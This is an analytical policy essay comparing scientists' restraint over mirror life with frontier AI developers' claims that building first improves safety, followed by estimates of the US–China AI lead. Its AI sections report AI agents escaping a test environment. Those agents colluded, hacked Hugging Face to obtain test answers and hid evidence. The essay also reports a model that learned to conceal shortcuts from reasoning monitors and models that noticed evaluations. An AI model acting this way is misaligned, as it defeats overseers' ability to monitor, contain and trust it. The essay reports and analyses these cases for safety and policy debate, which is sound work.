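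In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out that mirror organisms would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They concluded that nobody should create these organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Doctors might protect some patients with new drugs, and farmers might plant resistant crops, but nobody could protect every forest and ocean.

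### Researchers who gave up their own goal

Scientists had pointed out the danger as early as 1992, but research funders still saw mirror cells as an interesting challenge. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build them. Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the four leaders of the American project. In Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, she recalls that she worked on one part of the problem and was not equipped to judge what a mirror cell might do to ecosystems or human health. She joined the early discussions of the danger only because she also studied the safety of other new technologies. The participants could not think of a sure way to make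 mirror life safe, and she began to argue against it.

Adamala was giving up her own project, and most of her co-authors say they were sceptical at first, which makes their warning more credible. But they recommended that most research on ordinary synthetic cells continue, and Adamala's laboratory is a leader in that field, so she was not giving up all her work.

She credits the outcome partly to luck, because no procedure required anyone to consult an ecologist or an immunologist before the project began.

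### Evidence without the organism

Adamala and her colleagues based their case on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria and mirror molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune systems use to recognise an invader, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might keep multiplying inside the body. Adamala's group compared the ecological danger to that of an invasive species with few predators.

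Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025, *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*). But the German experts had no mirror bacterium to study either, and a whole bacterium might behave differently from its parts. For example, the sugar chains on its surface vary more in handedness than proteins do, so an immune system might respond to it more strongly than the protein experiments suggest.

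Scientists can reduce some of this uncertainty. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that they should next check whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria. They could test this with mirror molecules, without making anything alive. Fady and a colleague have already run computer simulations, which suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

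Such experiments could change the estimated risk a good deal without removing it. Suppose a global disaster requires a mirror bacterium to survive outdoors, evade most immune systems and spread widely. If we give each an invented, independent chance of 50%, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If safe experiments then cut the chance of immune evasion to 10%, the combined chance is still 2.5%, which is far too high for an experiment that could kill much of life on Earth. Bringing the figure close to zero would require strong evidence on every step. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by National University of Singapore scientists, acknowledges that some of the fears are extrapolations that nobody can confirm without creating the organism.

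The Centre for Long-Term Resilience warns that researchers who indiscriminately fill gaps in knowledge about mirror life could speed up the threat they want to prevent. It therefore tries to separate safe and necessary experiments from those that would bring mirror life closer.

### When the first success could be the disaster

The first-mover argument assumes that a developer can learn from early versions, but with mirror life there might be no second version. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that containment and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

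A careful laboratory could engineer a mirror bacterium to depend on a substance that does not exist in nature, much as biologists weakened *E. coli* in the 1970s. Adamala and her colleagues argue that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories. Other people could repeat the work without the safeguard.

In the earlier model of arrival dates, a careful leader had a 4% chance of causing a disaster, a less careful follower had a 10% chance, and somebody was certain to build the technology. Suppose instead that a follower might never build it, and that preparation removes none of the risk. Stopping is then safer if the chance that anyone else builds it is below 40%. If care helps much less, so that the leader's risk is 9%, that threshold rises to 90%. Even this comparison understates the risk of building first, because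 the leader's success would show others that a mirror organism was possible and how to make one.

Kalra and her colleagues at RAND reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They want the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so, and they treat countermeasures as a limited backup. Their strategy starts from the scientists' warning, and one of the RAND team, Matthew Nicotra, also signed the Science article, so RAND's work is not independent evidence of the danger.

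Researchers can still learn from studying mirror molecules and immune systems before governments write detailed rules. The first-mover argument is right on that point, but this learning does not require anyone to build a mirror organism first.

### The meetings and the rules

Many of the meetings since the warning have involved the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the scientists who wrote the warning discuss the risks with other experts. In 2025 scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and at Asilomar, where participants signed a statement against creating mirror life. In September they met in Manchester to discuss which research to restrict. The fund also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop, which took place later that month.

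UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" but those of mirror molecules low. It suggested a global forum to agree on limits.

Two organisations that work on arms control, the American NTI and the Chinese CACDA, issued their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* in February 2026. It reaffirmed their view that nobody should ever create mirror organisms, and called for national and international frameworks to guard against the risks. The statement came out of unofficial talks, so it commits neither government, but it does show that experts with access to officials in both countries could agree on the goal in public.

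The firmest rule so far is the American ban on federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. A footnote in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) includes the creation of mirror organisms in the ban. The ban does not stop privately funded work. Institutions that receive no federal money are only encouraged to comply, though they could lose future grants if they don't.

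Britain's main public research funder has simply added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. According to Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), RAND researchers complained in August 2026 that governments and scientists had recognised the problem but made no concerted effort to govern it. No binding global ban existed when experts met again in Singapore on 28 and 29 September.

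### Zhu's case against early bans

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has spent years making mirror versions of the molecules that copy and read genes. In a Nature commentary published the week of the Manchester meeting, Zhu (2025) agreed that preventing the creation of dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but argued that it was far too early to limit basic research.

Zhu's group took nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror protein. A living cell contains hundreds to thousands of kinds of components, many of them not yet described, and in a mirror cell they would all have to work together. Nobody could yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts. Zhu asked why, if such a distant possibility justified a moratorium, equally distant dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science wouldn't justify one too.

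The research could bring large benefits. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and provoke a milder immune response, so they could make better drugs. Mirror enzymes might break down plastics, and mirror sugars taste sweet but supply no calories. Zhu compares an early ban to banning molecular cloning long before it was used to make insulin.

Zhu instead proposes that governments keep updating their rules as knowledge grows, and treat the first ordinary self-replicating cell that scientists assemble from biological parts as the signal to prepare stricter ones. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to prepare. By then regulators would know more, and scientists might have developed mirror enzymes that could detect or destroy mirror organisms in the environment.

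Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, also worries about timing. She called the fears "very theoretical" and said a ban would be premature, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*. Two other critics quoted there, Sven Klussmann and David Van Valen, have companies that develop mirror-molecule drugs. Zhu also declared competing interests.

Adamala and her colleagues recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for research or medicine, as long as the aim was not a mirror bacterium, so much of this objection does not apply to their proposal. Companies can make such molecules by ordinary chemistry. Doctors already prescribe dialysis patients etelcalcetide, a drug made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium might be a convenient way to make such drugs, but that benefit is small compared with the possible harm.

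The checkpoint is a more serious proposal, and scientists may already be close to it. In July 2026, less than a year after Zhu's article, Adamala's team announced an ordinary synthetic cell that grew, copied its DNA and divided. According to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*, this "SpudCell" is not alive, because it cannot survive without regular supplies of food and ribosomes, the machinery that makes proteins. Scientific American reports that it also falters after about five rounds of division. Zhu could reasonably say that SpudCell does not count as a self-replicating cell, but it shows how easily people could argue about whether they had reached the checkpoint while the work continued.

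Governments might also need more time than the checkpoint would leave them. Cuéllar and his co-authors note that the major powers agreed in January 1946 to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. Scientists could take a decade to solve the remaining technical problems and still finish before diplomats reach an agreement. Zhu is right that detailed restrictions on molecular research would be premature, but banning attempts to make the organism would sacrifice very little now.

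### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that rule. They disagree about how much of the earlier research governments should also limit.

Adamala and her colleagues wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or of the mirror proteins a cell would need. The hardest dispute is about the mirror ribosome, which Zhu's group has been trying to build in simplified form since 2016. Zhu expects it to speed up drug discovery by making mirror proteins in quantity. Because it could also bring mirror life closer, Fady would prefer that nobody built one, but could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever took the next step.

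Gerald Epstein, a RAND physicist who writes in the same collection as Adamala, wants a wider gap. He argues that people who wish to cause a catastrophe cannot do the long and expensive research themselves, so legitimate laboratories should not do it for them. He accepts that this may sacrifice some useful science. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation GESDA, prefers clear and narrow limits, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

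Epstein's argument is strongest for steps useful mainly for building a whole cell. It is weaker for a tool with large medical benefits, unless that tool would remove one of the few remaining obstacles. The Singapore organisers suggest increasing scrutiny as researchers begin to combine capabilities. This seems sensible, but it would require someone to notice when researchers began doing so.

### Who might continue

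Those who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and there is no public sign that scientists have moved abroad to do so. Cuéllar and his colleagues cite an estimate that $500 million to $1 billion could shorten the work to less than ten years. The Congressional Research Service reports a higher estimate, that finishing within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. Several governments and a few very rich people could afford either amount.

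A government would gain little from building mirror bacteria. Releasing them as a weapon would endanger its own people and crops, and it could get mirror drugs more cheaply by other means. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, gave their owners an obvious strategic advantage. The lack of such an advantage probably explains the absence of a race better than the rules do, since most of the rules are recent and weak.

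But governments sometimes pursue weapons without a good reason. Soviet scientists promoted biological weapons partly to get money for biology, and the Soviet Union continued the work after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Kalra and her colleagues think somebody might reject the scientific warnings and pursue mirror life, or mistakenly believe that the organism would be a controllable weapon. They therefore advise the United States to work openly with China and to avoid statements that could make either country suspect the other.

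The delay caused by the restraint is also hard to estimate. Adamala's group gave up a goal it was unlikely to reach for many years. Work on synthetic cells and mirror molecules went on, so anyone who broke the consensus ten years from now would have much less left to do. George Church, another signatory, cites the SpudCell and a result from his own laboratory as significant advances, and Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) warns that mirror life may arrive sooner than scientists expected in 2024.

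### Five conditions for restraint

In a column for Mint, an Indian newspaper, the lawyer Rahul Matthan lists five conditions that he thinks made the restraint hold:

- The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
- Investors had not put money into making mirror organisms.
- There were few enough researchers for them to act together.
- No government had made winning a race to mirror life part of its strategy.
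- The pioneers were willing to give up their own projects.

Matthan adds that some scientists might still be pursuing mirror life if any one of the five had been missing. A single case cannot show that, and the recombinant DNA pause held for about seven months even though Stanford applied for a patent during it. Agreement on mirror life is also less complete than the list implies. BBC Science Focus reports that John Glass, who signed the warning, said pretty much everyone considers creating mirror life "a very, very bad idea". People can think so without agreeing that the harm would be uncontainable.

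The lack of commercial money and rival states probably mattered most, because either could have given someone a reason to ignore the pioneers. Both conditions could change. Companies already invest in mirror molecules, and a company that needed a mirror cell to make a valuable drug would have a strong reason to question the consensus.

The moratorium that Matthan says has held is a voluntary decision by a small number of scientists, supported by some funders, rather than a formal worldwide moratorium. In 2024 these scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so we would not expect one to exist two years later even if they had carried on. The restraint will face a real test when a laboratory has most of the necessary parts, a willing funder and a plausible claim that its own version would be safe.

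## Frontier AI: has building it first produced better safeguards?

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, already have willing funders and claim that their own versions will be safe. Dario Amodei runs one of the leading ones, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In two essays in the autumn of 2026, he argued that researchers can learn things from today's powerful models about how AI goes wrong that they could not learn from earlier ones, and that a careful company at the front can improve how everyone else builds AI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so he had a large financial interest in people believing this.

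### What a pause in 2023 would have been for

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei says a pause made little sense then, because it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

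Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If researchers had another year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on *alignment* (getting models to behave as their developers intend), he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore wants companies to improve their models more slowly, without stopping. His plan has three steps:

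1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check how it trains and safeguards its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

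His answer about 2023 is only partly convincing. Nobody could have studied deception in models that couldn't deceive, but people could have used the time to build more secure test environments, train evaluators and pass laws on reporting accidents, none of which requires a dangerous model.

In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic did not ask for stricter rules at that stage. The company expected serious risks but didn't know what form they would take, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. It supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures, and planned to use what people learned to design stricter laws.

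In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that research on AI risks could take decades to mature. He suggested that companies instead adopt rough safety rules early and keep revising them, much as they release and improve their products.

The comparison with bacteria also creates a problem for Amodei's current plan. If each generation of models can fail in ways the previous one could not, some of what researchers learn from today's models won't apply to much more capable ones.

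### A race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) explains how one company's safeguards could spread to others. Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes. Good practices also attract employees. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a race to the top.

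He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, so his claim is milder than the first-mover argument. He admits that although a leading company can influence others more, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company can still have some influence from behind.

Some evidence supports the race to the top. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and other leading companies followed with their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Soon after the essay of September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also admit independent evaluators, according to Alberto's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge.

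A company can also loosen a promise after its rivals have copied it. Anthropic committed in its 2023 policy to define its fourth level of safeguards, including early-warning tests, by the time a model reached the third level. When it released a third-level model in May 2025, it had described the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level but, according to Obsolete, not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in October 2024.

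AI companies seem to adopt each other's paperwork more readily than each other's restraint. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a brief pause in training after a serious security incident. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, criticised Anthropic for not responding to the announcement, even though it had spoken in favour of pausing and had reported incidents of its own. Amodei's call to slow down came about two weeks later.

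### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his commercial ambitions outweigh his worries, since he is not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

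Anthropic's interest in the plan is a good reason not to let the company write the details, though it doesn't show that the plan is bad. Karpf's charge that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself fits the November essay less well, because by then Amodei was proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace of development. In passages that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

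Other critics want AI companies to stop. In October 2025 the Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and an AI adviser to the Pope were among those who called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that everyone will probably die if AI soon becomes able to improve itself without human help. thezvi also points out that governments could stop the laboratories, or the laboratories could choose to stop.

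If that fear is right, the first-mover argument fails as it does with mirror life, because nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone. Researchers could also still study existing models during a stop, so Amodei's gold mine is as much a reason to stop building stronger models as to build them a little more slowly.

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a stop to AI development: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason applies only to a stop that those states don't join, and thezvi asks him whether he would support one that included everybody. The third reason is the crux, and thezvi finds that Amodei's essay doesn't explain why he believes it or how he would discover he was wrong.

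Supporters of a stop have to explain who would enforce it and how long it would last. They would also lose the chance to observe failures that appear only in stronger models, but that loss matters only if somebody eventually builds those models.

### The agents that escaped at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models were working as *agents*, which carry out long tasks using software tools. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and was testing how well the models could hack in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

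About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, found that the agents had shared tricks and covered up evidence, and that some had urged others to sacrifice themselves for the group.

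Nobody could have seen this failure in a model from 2023. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and to work closely with other agents. The incident therefore supports Amodei's claim that powerful models reveal failures that weaker ones cannot.

But OpenAI had already learned enough to prevent the attack. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. On 27 June, an automatic warning led another team to evidence of the message board. The attack came on 11 July, more than six weeks after the first sign, and OpenAI took another week to work out what had happened. METR had also published a report in May describing 44 incidents at several companies, including escapes from test environments, according to The Decoder's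 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI has since promised to isolate its test environments better, restrict internet access, control access to its models' files and spend more computing power on monitoring what models write as they reason. All but the last are ordinary computer security measures that engineers knew about long before frontier AI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, complains that AI companies often ignore safety methods well established in other industries.

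The incident did little harm compared with how much it taught. The agents copied private code from Hugging Face and exposed some of OpenAI's internal data, but nobody was hurt. Hugging Face bore part of the harm without having agreed to the experiment. The next incident may be much more harmful. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over large parts of the internet and cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

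### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers a chance to notice when a model plans to cheat. Developers could penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. Google observed the effects of a similar penalty when one for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training.

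Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. The penalty had partly taught it not to mention them, so anyone who relied on reading its reasoning would have been too optimistic.

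Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. It seems to have had this rule already, in which case the accident mostly confirmed an existing safeguard. The lesson is still valuable because Google's monitoring, like OpenAI's new monitoring, depends on models being frank. Google monitors the reasoning and actions of its Gemini 4 Argon model and can stop a task that goes beyond what the user intended, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*.

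Discovering this required a model that reasons in writing and takes shortcuts, but probably not the best model in the world. Once Google published the result, any developer could avoid the same mistake.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

The third finding comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI in their work. Only someone with access to unreleased models could have measured this so well. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's figure on the same index rose to 1.9 when METR included newer models.

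Amodei was calling for a slower pace while METR was collecting this evidence. If a dangerous capability is one year away at Anthropic's current speed, the company would have to halve that speed to gain the extra year he wants, which would return it to roughly its earlier pace. In his three steps, he does not say how much any company should slow down.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might have given others "a roadmap" for going faster.

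That is a reasonable worry, but it weakens the case for building first, because others can't learn from evidence the leader keeps secret. Google could publish its finding because it helps people make models safer without making them much more powerful. Knowledge about how AI speeds up research helps make models both safer and more powerful, so a leader has good reasons, some of them commercial, to keep it secret. No specific safeguard had followed by the time METR published its report, although McCandlish promised new security measures and a report from the company itself.

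### Learning without the lead

METR does not build frontier models, yet it produced two important findings in 2026. For its May report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. None of these companies would readily have shown a competitor that much, so METR could compare these models in a way no leading developer could.

Governments can learn from models built abroad too. The British government's AI Security Institute helped test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested in about 13% of automated tests, according to G4Media's *Cred că mă testați*. This raised the possibility that earlier models had also noticed they were being tested and played along, and Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests.

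The institute has since tested much stronger models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some extra access. Even so, the result supported OpenAI's decision to put both models in its highest category of cyber risk.

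What outsiders learn depends on what a company lets them see and publish, as the table shows.

| Who was learning | What they could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, about its own agents | Everything it had recorded | Whatever it chose |
| Three outside investigators at OpenAI | More than 1,000 transcripts during six days in its offices, but not the main model | A 91-page report on a period that OpenAI chose |
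| Six METR employees based at Anthropic since October | Internal tools and staff, but not customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture | Their findings, except for details that Anthropic may remove in categories set beforehand |
| SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats | The chapter on biological and chemical weapons in one Anthropic risk report | Only what Anthropic approved |

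The investigators needed more than their six days at OpenAI. They understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They also had to use AI to read most of the transcripts, and it often accepted the rogue agents' explanations. The investigation did not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, thinks may have mattered more than the one on Hugging Face.

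The arrangement at Anthropic is considerably better. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings and that METR can publicly question what Anthropic removes. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those examiners and can impose heavy fines. He also expects poorly paid evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at the companies they examine, and fears a repeat of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's failure to check Enron.

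METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from the companies for its work, though they give it access and let it use their models for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That answers part of Karpf's objection. But the company still chooses its evaluators and could end the arrangement, so an evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism. A law could fix this by letting a public body choose the evaluators and guaranteeing their access.

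Outside evaluators need somebody to build the models, but they don't need to work for the leading developer or live in its country. A government that wants to base its rules on evidence therefore has a strong reason to secure access to frontier models and a much weaker one to lead in building them.

A leading country does have legal power over its AI companies. Britain's institute can test an American model when the company cooperates, but the American government can order the company to withdraw the model.

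### From lessons to rules

The United States has used that power at least once. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were not available again until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. Companies now take the voluntary process seriously. Google said it was taking part before the wider release of Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*.

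Within about two months, the Hugging Face incident had influenced what companies promised. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. They also agreed that companies should make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the wording on hacking to the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

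The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company can choose a lenient auditor and still comply. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

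California, New York and Illinois have gone further by passing transparency laws, which Anthropic supported. In Congress, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to make companies report incidents and containment failures, and is co-sponsoring a frontier AI bill.

The European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act, without having a leading AI company. It can regulate foreign companies because they want to sell to Europeans, and it draws on outside expertise, including technical support that METR gives to the European AI Office. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postpones the law's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties mostly concern sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, so more experience of building frontier models would have done little to help Europeans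 write them.

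## Frontier AI: would an American slowdown hand China the lead?

Ten days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China. He added that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they create, but also to stay ahead of China. Both men's remarks appear in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which took them from Reuters.

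The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so every month counted.

Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead, so he wants to widen the lead with tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models. Other analysts think the United States has room to slow down even without an agreement with China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, reached that conclusion in December 2026, and Avi Parrack argued much the same for the research organisation Forethought that October.

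Chinese commentators were suspicious of everyone involved. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the state newspaper Global Times that no company would actually slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it carried on. Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought that technology companies and politicians alike wanted to preserve American dominance. Amodei's requests for tighter controls are consistent with that aim, but a slowdown would work against it by giving Chinese laboratories time to catch up.

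### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. Every model to top the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI has found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. These include most of the leading Chinese models.

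By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's best public model scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The firm had recently changed its tests, which lowered the Chinese scores slightly.

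When all good models score close to the maximum on a test, one can be many months behind another and score only a few points lower. Sputnik cites a finding by Stanford researchers that the best American and Chinese models differed by only 2.7%, but a gap that small could still correspond to a long lag.

Release dates can also understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch's average, for a total lead of about nine months. The extra two months are the article author's personal estimate.

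### What the compute ratios count

Optimism about a slowdown rests mostly on America's advantage in compute. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese rent abroad. ChinaTalk says this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, based on how AI capabilities have grown with compute in the past.

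Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so each doubling of the ratio adds roughly the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each doubling worth about 3.25 months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

By this rule, American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose about three months of their lead. The rule is rough. It gives 11 months for a tenfold compute advantage, whereas Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates one to two years.

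Other analysts give much lower ratios. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1 for the two countries as a whole, but only about 3.5 to 1 for one leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart. According to Just Security, the Federal Reserve found in October 2025 that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI capacity and China 14%, which works out at 5.3 to 1.

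| Ratio | What it compares | Lead by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | Compute available to the leading laboratories in each country | 13 months |
| 9 to 1 | All AI compute in each country | 10 months |
| 5.3 to 1 | High-end AI capacity that each country controls | 8 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American laboratory and one Chinese laboratory | 6 months |

The 16 to 1 figure covers only compute for training models, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. A national total also includes chips used to answer customers' questions or run other companies' software. The ratio for single laboratories is lower because several large American developers share their country's advantage. These differences probably don't fully explain the gap between the estimates, because for both laboratory figures to be right, the United States would need four to five times as many comparable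 laboratories as China. The analysts may also disagree about how many chips China has.

The choice of compute ratio affects how much Chinese laboratories seem to depend on American ones. If the true ratio is 16 to 1, the Chinese laboratories are only about half as far behind as their compute would suggest, so something else must be helping them. If it is 3.5 to 1, their compute alone roughly explains the seven-month lag.

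### Drafting

ChinaTalk uses the term *drafting* to describe how a follower in AI advances faster by using what the leader has already done. In cycling, a rider who drafts stays close behind another to meet less wind and save energy.
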